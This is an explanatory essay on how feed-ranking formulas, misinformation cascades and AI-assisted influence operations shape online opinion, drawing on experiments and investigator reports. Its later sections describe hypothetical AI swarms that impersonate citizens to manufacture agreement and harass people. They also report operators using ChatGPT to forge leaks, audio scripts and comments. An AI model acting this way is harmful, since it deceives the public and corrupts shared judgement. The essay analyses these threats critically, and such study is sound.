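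Adding hidden bots to a discussion forum will change the discussion even if the human members carry on as before, because bots behave differently from people. The bots will also respond to each other, and members who can tell which accounts are bots will treat those accounts differently. Once members suspect that bots are present, they may start to distrust other humans, even in conversations that no bot has joined.

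In one experiment covered by the 2024 review, groups of people had to coordinate their choices across a network. Researchers added bots that sometimes acted at random, which would probably look like a fault in a bot examined on its own. This helped the groups find a solution faster, provided the bots were only slightly random and held central positions in the network. The bots even reduced conflicts between pairs of humans.

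The 2024 review leaves out recommendation systems, which it treats as background infrastructure, but its argument fits Facebook in 2018 quite well. The negative posts resulted from Facebook's formula, the political parties and the readers together. The formula contained no instruction to favour insults, some of the parties would have preferred to be more positive, and readers were only commenting on what they saw.

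Still, an outcome that is hard to predict can be easy to change. Tsvetkova and colleagues discuss the flash crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that high-speed trading programs worsened but did not cause. One proposed remedy is to process trades in batches at slower intervals, so that being fastest matters less. This changes the conditions for all traders, and nobody has to work out which one was at fault. On this view, regulators should also pay attention to the mix of machines in a system, because programs with similar data and goals tend to react the same way at the same time.

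### Telling the answers apart

If owners are in control, changing the ranking should change the outcome even when everyone else behaves as before, and undoing the change should reverse it. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) comes close to testing this, using 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations over nearly a decade. Reactions to news fell sharply while Facebook was demoting it, although the supply of news was unaffected. They jumped in early 2025, when the company ended the policy. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that the 2018 change also had a large effect, immediately and lastingly altering the political share of people's feeds.

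Participants who control a social machine should be able to get a result that its owner opposes without leaving. Facebook's voters could not do this. Wikipedia's editors are in a stronger position because they write and revise many of the rules, which is why Cristianini and Scantamburlo describe Wikipedia as a hybrid rather than a fully autonomous machine.

A machine beyond its owner's control would keep producing results that the owner was trying to prevent. Facebook's feed did this when the demotions failed, but in the case of the angry emoji, changing one weight was enough to stop it. The feed seems to have been autonomous only between adjustments.

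The interaction view predicts that the same rule will affect different groups differently, and there is some support for this. The Reuters Institute interviewed editors and managers at 12 newspapers and broadcasters after the 2018 change and found that its impact varied widely. Outlets that had become more active on Facebook generally lost fewer interactions, and some gained.

For large commercial feeds, the evidence of control is strongest for owners. Owners can change a feed's goal over everyone else's objections, and the effects are large enough for outsiders to measure, though owners don't determine every result.

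Outsiders find it much harder to show that a particular ranking change caused a particular social harm. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) explains how the 2018 change could have created a loop that increased both engagement and ideological segregation. The research covered more than six million news links from 2017 to 2020 and found a rise in polarisation, but the researchers told Catalan News that they could not establish a direct causal link (*UPF study finds increase in ideological polarization and biased or false news*). Shaw, in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, uses the same change to estimate how much echo chambers amplify misinformation. The estimate's accuracy depends on the model's assumption that people share news partly to protect their reputations.

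Another group of researchers found that Republican groups did better on Facebook from late 2018, even though Democratic ones posted more. They suspected the new ranking was the cause, but told Engadget they couldn't be sure without seeing the algorithm (*Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*).

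## How does feed ranking change what people see and think?

Facebook's 2018 change showed that a new ranking formula can alter what publishers and political parties post. Its effect on readers is harder to establish, because someone who sees a lot of angry posts may follow angry people. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen users and compare those users with others whose feeds stay the same.

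### From candidate posts to a feed

The software behind a ranked feed first gathers candidate posts, usually recent ones from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A model trained on past behaviour predicts the person's reactions to each. To turn these predictions into a score, the software multiplies the probability of each reaction by a weight, which the company chooses, and adds up the results:

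score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Filters remove posts that break the platform's rules or that the person has already seen. The app shows the rest in order of score.

In spring 2023, Twitter (renamed X that July) published the weights its feed ranking gives to actions such as likes, retweets and replies. No major platform had done so before, according to computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. In the first version, a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics explains in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports that Twitter soon revised the weights to 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. A reply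 that the post's author engaged with counted for 75, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*.

Suppose a user's candidate posts include a photo of a neighbour's garden and a post blaming the mayor for the town's tap water. The model estimates a 10% chance that the user will like the photo and a 1% chance of a reply. Counting only these two reactions, the photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185. The post about the mayor has estimated chances of 4% and 3%, so it scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.425. The user is more than twice as likely to like the photo, but the post about the mayor ranks higher because one reply counts for as much as 27 likes. This can happen without any rule favouring arguments, because the formula gives angry and friendly replies the same weight.

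The full formula also included negative reactions. Narayanan points out that a predicted click on "not interested in this tweet" had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by spending some time rejecting posts.

Outsiders still can't use the formula to predict which posts will reach many people. Twitter kept the trained models private because releasing them would have exposed users' data, and without them nobody else could calculate the probabilities. Even a known change to the score has an unpredictable effect on reach. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warns that the posts' reach could have grown by a smaller or larger factor, because users' reactions to the extra posts affect what the software shows next.

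### X's present system

X published the code of a new system in January 2026. It uses the design of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). According to xAI's own documentation, *x-algorithm*, the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows, searches the rest of X for others, and uses a single Grok-based model to predict reactions to both kinds.

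Twitter's 2023 formula used ten kinds of reaction. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a personal blog post, counts about sixty predictions in the newer code, including whether the user will copy the link, mute the author or report the post, and how many seconds they will look at it. The software still multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.

X released these weights in August 2026 along with much more of its code, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes a TechCrunch report. A like still counts for 0.5, but in a recent set of weights a reply counts for only 5. The garden photo would now score 0.10 and the post about the mayor 0.17, so the post about the mayor would still rank first, but by less. However, a report to the moderators counts for −234. If the model predicted even a 0.1% chance that the user would report the post about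 the mayor, that post's score would fall by 0.234, putting it below the photo.

Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs exactly the code it publishes, and the company can change the weights at any time. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, also expresses doubt that publishing part of the code clarifies much. Researchers therefore have to study actual feeds to find out how they affect people.

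### What engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then answered questions about all of the tweets, mixed in random order. Because the chronological list already reflected whom people had chosen to follow, any difference between the lists came from the ranking.

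The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one. Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The algorithm's selection also expressed more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24, and made users feel worse about the other side, by 0.17.

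Users didn't particularly want these political tweets. When asked whether they would like to see more tweets like these, they rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall (0.06) but its political choices lower (−0.18). Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. Engagement therefore seems a poor guide to what people want from political posts.

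A later study of 715 X users had a similar result, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The researchers surveyed each person about 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. They found that X's algorithmic "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the person's values than posts that matched them. People often reply to a post because they object to it, and the system then shows them more posts like it.

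An obvious remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by reordering the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated. The resulting feeds contained less anger and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side as before. The small pool may partly explain this, since a platform could find civil posts from political opponents that weren't among those twenty tweets.

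*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes experiments with 141 and 250 people in which users set how much weight a feed should give to different values. It reports that the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-based feeds. The team that ran the 715-person study has built a similar browser extension, but acknowledges that it could produce feeds that only echo the user's tastes.

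### Turning the algorithm off and on

An audit like Milli's measures reactions to single tweets, minutes after people read them. It can't show whether months of such tweets change anyone's politics. During the 2020 US election, academics tested for longer-term effects with Meta's cooperation. They gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one and measured their attitudes up to three months after the switch.

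The chronological feeds contained a substantially different mix of political posts, and people used the platforms less. But the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or on affective polarisation, the difference between how people feel about their own party's supporters and the other party's. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists related experiments on Meta's platforms that limited reshared posts, demoted like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. None of these experiments detected an effect on polarisation either.

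Most of these users had been reading ranked feeds for years, so the experiment tested what happens when the algorithm is switched off, and it doesn't show that ranking has no political effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested switching the algorithm both on and off. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About a quarter of the users had been on the chronological feed beforehand, so some people switched the algorithm on, others switched it off and the rest kept the feed they already had.

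The table gives the effect of switching, compared with staying on the same feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
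| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce differences as large. These effects are small but not trivial. For example, 25.2% of those who switched the algorithm on considered the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The change seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

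The content of the feeds helps explain the direction. Some participants let the researchers record the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic version, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, so this preference may not have begun with Musk.

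Gauthier and colleagues also found a likely reason why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. People who switched it on began following more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout. People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts, so they continued to see much of the same material.

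This explanation also fits the 2020 result, but it isn't certain. The users who started on the chronological feed had made an unusual choice. They were somewhat older, more likely to have been to college, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the contrast between switching on and switching off, but the groups may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as a desire for control. A small sample is a less likely explanation, because the comparison that showed no effects included 3,759 people, while the one that showed effects included only 1,206.

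### Moving hostile posts

A chronological feed changes many things at once. It may remove some hostile posts, but it also removes popular jokes and brings back dull posts from news outlets. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

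The researchers recruited 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a server before they saw it. There, a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the posts in an average feed.

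The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group, which reduced exposure to them by 91%, and inserted more hostile posts into the feeds of another, which raised exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group.

Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. That comparison may make the effect sound larger than it is, since two degrees out of 100 is a small change. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error for the warming that runs from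 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But two changes of similar size in opposite directions are harder to attribute to chance than one would be.

In response to questions the extension showed inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about five points less anger and about four points less sadness, out of 100. The survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions, so these changes were probably short-lived.

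Most participants hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers detected no change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reshared posts, although they note that a larger study might find small differences.

### Six months on three platforms

Stray and colleagues then ran a much longer test, with ranking methods that they partly chose through a competition among researchers. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what participants saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The sample contained 9,386 American adults. The researchers assigned 2,729 of them to a control group and divided the rest among five methods:

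- One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same but also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value, which is a form of bridging-based ranking.
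- The last added news from 95 credible outlets with varied political leanings, matched to topics the person was interested in.

Affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across all five methods. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own. This isn't directly comparable with Piccardi's 2.1 degrees, which covers only feelings towards the other party. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

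Only two methods had a statistically significant effect on polarisation when considered separately. Adding news reduced it by 0.044 standard deviations, and moving outrage down the feed and constructive posts up reduced it by 0.042. The experiment wasn't large enough to show that these two methods were better than the others.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the average result. First, Stray and colleagues had said in advance that they would examine ten main outcomes. Even if the new rankings had changed nothing, there would have been about a 40% chance of at least one statistically significant result, assuming the outcomes were independent. Second, many participants had stopped answering surveys by the end, though the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the treatment and control groups. But polarisation fell under all five methods, and Piccardi's experiment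 had found an effect in the same direction.

The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Even people who received extra news did not know significantly more about the news. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports a more hopeful result from a controlled online experiment, in which different ranking rules affected how accurate people's beliefs were. But effects found outside people's real feeds may not carry over to them.

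Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this effect came from the methods that added news or challenged stereotypes. In Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray offers two possible reasons: the team had not tested the methods on users beforehand, and reading more news about the other side may be "kind of a downer".

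The effect on use may matter more to platforms. People spent about 19 more seconds a day on X, but about 22 fewer on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, so the title of Stray's article fits X better than the other two platforms. The researchers don't know why X was different. The losses were small, but a company might still care about losing 22 seconds per user per day, as Facebook's reluctance to weaken its 2018 formula suggests.

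### Why the results differ

These experiments conflict less than they seem to. The 2020 Meta studies and Gauthier's study both found that switching between an algorithmic and a chronological feed did not change affective polarisation. Piccardi's and Stray's experiments, which selected posts by their content, did change it. Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives this difference in method as the most likely reason its results differ from those of the Meta studies. Someone who follows hostile accounts will still see hostile posts in chronological order.

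The political effects Gauthier found were on opinions about policies and current events. These may be easier to shift in seven weeks than feelings about a party, which people often hold for decades. So a feed could make someone more conservative on Ukraine without making them dislike Democrats more.

Piccardi's treatment lasted a week and had an effect, the 2020 studies ran for up to three months and found none, and Stray's experiment ran for six months and found a small one, so length alone doesn't explain much about why the results differ. Length matters more for judging whether an effect would last. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so their result probably isn't just a reaction to novelty. Piccardi's could be, since nobody checked whether the warmer feelings lasted after the hostile posts came back.

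Past exposure also complicates audits that compare a ranked feed with a chronological one. Over the years, people follow accounts the algorithm has shown them and writers learn what it rewards, so the chronological feed also reflects some of the algorithm's influence. For this reason, Milli and colleagues think the long-term effects on content may be larger than the differences they measured.

Effects on a whole network are the hardest to test. In all these experiments, the researchers changed the feeds of a few thousand people while millions of others kept the usual ranking. A politician who did well by insulting opponents had no reason to stop, because almost the entire audience still saw the insults. If a platform changed everyone's ranking, the insults would reach fewer people and the politician might try something else. The Polish party responded to the opposite incentive when it posted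 more negative messages after Facebook's 2018 change.

Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did. They note that less polarised users also share less polarising material, so a change in one person's feed could affect their friends' feeds. Their extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on phones. These are good reasons to expect a larger effect, but the experiment couldn't test them, and other effects of a platform-wide change might make the reduction smaller. Writers would have as much incentive to game the new formula as they had to game the old one, for example by putting an attack inside a compassionate personal story that a classifier scores highly.

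A platform could measure such effects by changing the ranking for entire communities and comparing them with similar communities that kept the old one. Outside researchers can't do that with a browser extension. Some members of Stray's team are now building ranking software that will let users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, choose feeds like the ones in the experiment. The software would bring the methods to phones and to more people, but it wouldn't replace a randomised test, because people who choose such a feed may already differ from those who don't.

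## How do false claims spread, and what do AI-run accounts add?

A claim can appear in a feed only after somebody posts it, and it usually spreads further when other people share it. People posted and shared false claims long before chatbots existed, so studies from those years give a baseline for judging what AI-run accounts add.

Many such accounts belong to influence operations, which are coordinated, usually covert efforts to change what people believe or do. An operation can publish thousands of posts that hardly anyone sees, and people can see a post without changing their minds. How much an operation posts, how many people it reaches and whether it changes their opinions therefore need separate evidence, but the people who expose an operation can often measure only how much it posts.

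### True and false stories on Twitter

The best-known comparison of true and false stories comes from MIT's Laboratory for Social Machines. In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral began with claims that six fact-checking organisations had judged true, false or mixed. They searched Twitter for replies that linked to the fact-checkers' sites, traced each reply back to the tweet it answered and collected that tweet's retweets. A tweet and its unbroken chain of retweets form a cascade. The data covered about 126,000 cascades between 2006 and 2017, involving about 3 million people.

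False claims reached more people than true ones, and did so sooner. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, but the largest 1% of repost chains carrying false stories routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False political news spread further than any other kind of false news.

The accounts involved don't explain the difference. Those that spread false claims tended to have fewer followers, be less active and have joined Twitter more recently. After adjusting for these factors, Vosoughi and colleagues found that people were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one.

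The researchers suspected that people shared false rumours partly because they were novel. For about 5,000 users, they compared the rumours each person retweeted with a sample of the tweets that person could have seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours differed more from those earlier tweets than true ones did, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. This fits the idea that people like to share what is new, but it doesn't prove that novelty caused the retweets.

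Fact-checkers might also have skewed the sample by choosing unusual stories. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore had three students check 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had investigated, and found nearly identical patterns. But a rumour-detection program had selected these cascades, so the result applies only to rumours and contested claims, and doesn't show that false stories spread faster than ordinary, undisputed news.

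"The spread of true and false news online" used detection software to remove automated accounts, or bots, from its data, then put them back. The bots sped up true and false stories about equally, so the faster spread of false stories had to come from human choices. Bots can still do harm, because speeding up every story brings false claims to more people. The bots in the study were also much simpler than an account run by a language model, and the result depends on how well the software could recognise them.

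Vosoughi and colleagues had reported that false stories also travelled through longer chains of people and branched more. But larger cascades usually have longer chains anyway. When Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the same data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* and compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in shape almost disappeared. False stories seem to spread in much the same way as true ones and to differ mainly in "basic infectiousness", the chance that a person who sees a claim passes it on.

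A small difference in infectiousness can greatly change how widely a story spreads. Suppose each share of a story leads, on average, to 0.8 more. The expected total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, which adds up to 5. If each share leads to 0.9 more, the total is 10. A platform that made people slightly less willing to share false claims could therefore shrink cascades considerably, but it probably couldn't recognise a false story from the shape of its cascade.

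The shapes of retweet cascades are uncertain because Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original poster, even if the person found it through a friend's retweet, so researchers have to infer the chain. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade. The finding that false stories reached more people is more reliable because it requires only a count of people.

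### A small group of users

Most people rarely share false stories. A study of the 2016 American election, described in University at Buffalo's *On Twitter, 'supersharers' spread majority of fake news* (2019), found that fewer than 1% of users shared 80% of the fake news. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, found a similar pattern in 2020, when 2,107 people in a panel of 664,391 registered voters accounted for 80% of it. They also found that sharing of other political news was uneven, but less so, with 11,199 people accounting for 80% of it.

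These supersharers seemed to be retweeting fake news by hand, even though they posted it all day as a bot might. Women, older adults and Republicans were overrepresented among them. The supersharers reached 5.2% of the registered voters on Twitter. Prominent accounts can play a similar role. *The Role of AI Agents for Online Information Disorders* (Pierri, 2025) describes research in which about 800 verified Twitter accounts were responsible for 35% of the daily reshares of vaccine misinformation.

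Exposure is similarly uneven. Before the 2016 election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined repeated surveys of 1,496 American users with records of the posts in their timelines. They estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts. But 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%.

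Those users were also among the least likely to need persuading. Self-described strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. Even in the last month of the campaign, the average timeline contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. By election day, most of the Russian posts arrived as retweets by ordinary accounts that people followed, so the operation depended on people sharing its posts for much of its reach.

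Eady and colleagues then checked whether people who had more of the posts in their timelines changed their views more between April and the election. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or votes. For the choice between Clinton and Trump, they estimated a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

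That interval makes a large effect on these users unlikely, but the study wasn't an experiment and covered only Twitter. It didn't test the effect of hacked material, another alleged part of the Russian effort. It also didn't measure whether news about the operation made Americans trust their elections less, which may have been one of the aims.

### What an AI swarm would change

The Internet Research Agency relied on people to run its accounts, which limited how much it could publish and how quickly it could adapt. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI could largely remove these limits. *Science* published the article in 2026, and its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa.

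An AI swarm is a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards a shared aim and adapt to responses. Under the full definition in *Science*, a malicious swarm also varies its tone and content, needs little human supervision and can work across several platforms. An older bot network might post one slogan from a thousand accounts, whereas the accounts in a swarm could make different arguments in different voices, remember earlier conversations and drop whatever got no reaction.

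Someone who asks a chatbot for fifty comments and then posts them hasn't created a swarm, because they still choose the targets, remember what happened and decide what to try next. Much of what news reports call AI propaganda is this simpler kind.

Schroeder and colleagues worry most about manufactured agreement. People judge a claim partly by who else seems to accept it, and often give this more weight than the evidence. A swarm of AI-run accounts could post the same opinion in groups that normally disagree and like its own posts, making the opinion appear to have support across political divides. Neighbours may ignore one stranger who says that a town's tap water is unsafe, but if forty accounts that look like local parents, a plumber and a retired nurse describe similar symptoms, their posts look like forty separate observations. Each post could be mild and hard to disprove.

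Agents could also harass journalists or politicians until they withdraw from public life, and fill the Web with pages meant to end up in chatbots' training data. Fear of swarms could also do damage, because people who suspect that many accounts are fake may retreat into private groups or dismiss real opponents as bots. Some operators might be happy to get caught if their exposure spread enough confusion.

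Schroeder and colleagues present these risks as conditional. They expect the risks to be worse on platforms that reward engagement regardless of its source, and they acknowledge that people may respond by relying more on professional journalism. They doubt that well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones, because people who refuse to deceive or impersonate others would be competing without the most effective tactics.

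### How much a thousand opinions are worth

A crowd can make a better estimate than an expert, but only if its members make different mistakes. A short calculation shows how much accuracy the crowd loses when they make the same ones.

Suppose n residents each estimate how many people in the town have fallen ill. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors vary, and the errors of any two residents have correlation r. In the simplest case, r is the share of the variance that comes from something everybody has in common, such as a misleading post they all read. The remaining share, 1 − r, is peculiar to each person. Averaging the estimates divides the personal part by n but leaves the common part as it was:

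variance of the average = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

If there were m residents whose errors were fully independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the number of independent opinions that would carry the same information:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,000 opinions with a correlation of 0.1, m is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Adding more people hardly helps:

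| Correlation between errors | 100 opinions are worth | 1,000 opinions are worth | 1,000,000 opinions are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A crowd of any size provides no more information than 1/r independent opinions, where r is the correlation between its members' opinions. Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people from one village, who are likely to resemble each other.

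Agreement is weaker evidence when people's errors are correlated. If a thousand residents each had their own water tested and all reached the same conclusion, their agreement would be strong evidence because their errors would be largely independent.

If one operator controls a thousand accounts that all push the same claim, their correlation is close to 1, and together they are equivalent to about one independent opinion. A reader who takes them for a thousand strangers will give them far too much weight, and the reader's own opinion will become less independent too. If reading the fake accounts raised the correlation among 1,000 real residents from 0.01 to 0.1, the residents' combined judgement would fall from the equivalent of about 91 independent opinions to 10, even if they all kept speaking honestly. The formula may understate the harm, because it treats the shared error as random,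 whereas an operator would choose its direction.

Opinions on social media were never independent, because people read the same news, follow the same celebrities and see the posts that ranking systems select. If the correlation between opinions is already 0.1, raising it to 0.15 only reduces the value of 1,000 opinions from about 10 independent ones to about 7. A swarm of AI-run accounts might therefore do the most damage where people still form their views fairly separately, such as in a local forum or product reviews. These correlations are only illustrations, and researchers would need to measure them in real discussions to know how much independence a swarm could remove.

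### Operations that investigators have caught

In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X. The department said an AI-assisted system had created fictitious profiles for these accounts, many of them supposedly American, to promote Russian government positions. It said the Russian state broadcaster RT had developed the system and Russia's security service, the FSB, operated it. X suspended the accounts that were still active. The director of the FBI called the action the first disruption of a Russian-sponsored bot farm enhanced by generative AI. The announcement identified who was behind the accounts, which is often the hardest part of investigating such campaigns, but gave no evidence that the accounts had changed anyone's mind.

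Better evidence about output comes from a propaganda site with ties to Russia that began using generative AI. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared its articles from before and after the change. The site published more after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility, even though mass-produced articles might have been easier to dismiss. But the researchers gave participants the articles to read, so the experiment can't show whether the extra articles attracted more readers.

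Many of these operations have struggled to find readers. When OpenAI first reported removing influence operations, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, said AI could help an operation produce more but didn't solve the problem of distribution, according to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024).

Several cases from 2026 fit his view. In June, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that had produced posts criticising American data centres. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found no evidence that this campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. In August, the company banned Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). According to the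 security company Bitdefender, OpenAI judged the campaign's immediate reach to be limited. Typical posts got few views, although some of the Telegram channels involved had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

Later in August, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, only 200 of them were posting about data centres. X didn't explain what the others were doing, how it had linked the accounts to China or how many people had seen their posts. So the case suggests little more than that somebody could create a very large number of accounts.

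Many of the 200 accounts' arguments weren't obviously false. For example, they claimed that data centres raise household electricity bills, a concern that some data supports. X described the debate as legitimate. A fact-checker who examined such posts one at a time might find nothing wrong, because the deception is about who is speaking and how many speakers there are. This is close to the manufactured agreement that Schroeder and colleagues describe, though X gave no indication that AI agents were coordinating the accounts.

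### False fronts in Latin America and the Middle East

OpenAI had rated most of the influence operations it found at 1 or 2 on a six-point scale of impact. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company gave one Russian operation a 5 and an Iranian one a 4. These two operations are the best evidence for the claim that AI-assisted operations can reach a wide public, but neither relied mainly on automated accounts.

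OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* calls the Russian operation "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented head of a supposed think tank called the Social Research Center. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. They also used it to write reports to their superiors (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). Some of these reports covered wages and whom to hire or fire, which helped persuade OpenAI's investigators that the Russians controlled the center.

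The center's staff in Latin America were real people. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, they apparently did their research in good faith without knowing whom they worked for, and much of what the center published seems to have been their own work. The operation used AI to create a fictitious director and a good deal of paperwork, but it still needed human employees to be convincing.

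Its main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation. In Ecuador, the operators spread fake recordings in which the Ukrainian consul seemed to insult Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

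A government usually denies a rumour because it thinks enough people have heard it, so the denial is evidence that the rumour spread. It's much weaker evidence that people believed it, and a quick denial may have kept some people from believing it. OpenAI's rating of 5 is best read as a judgement about how far the claims spread.

The people running the Iranian operation posed as seven invented journalists and offered online publications articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write to editors, and they also generated batches of social media comments. OpenAI found almost 100 published or republished articles, dating from July 2025 to October 2026, in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Antoniuk reports that the comments attracted few likes, views or replies, and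 Johnson reports that the articles often got little reaction.

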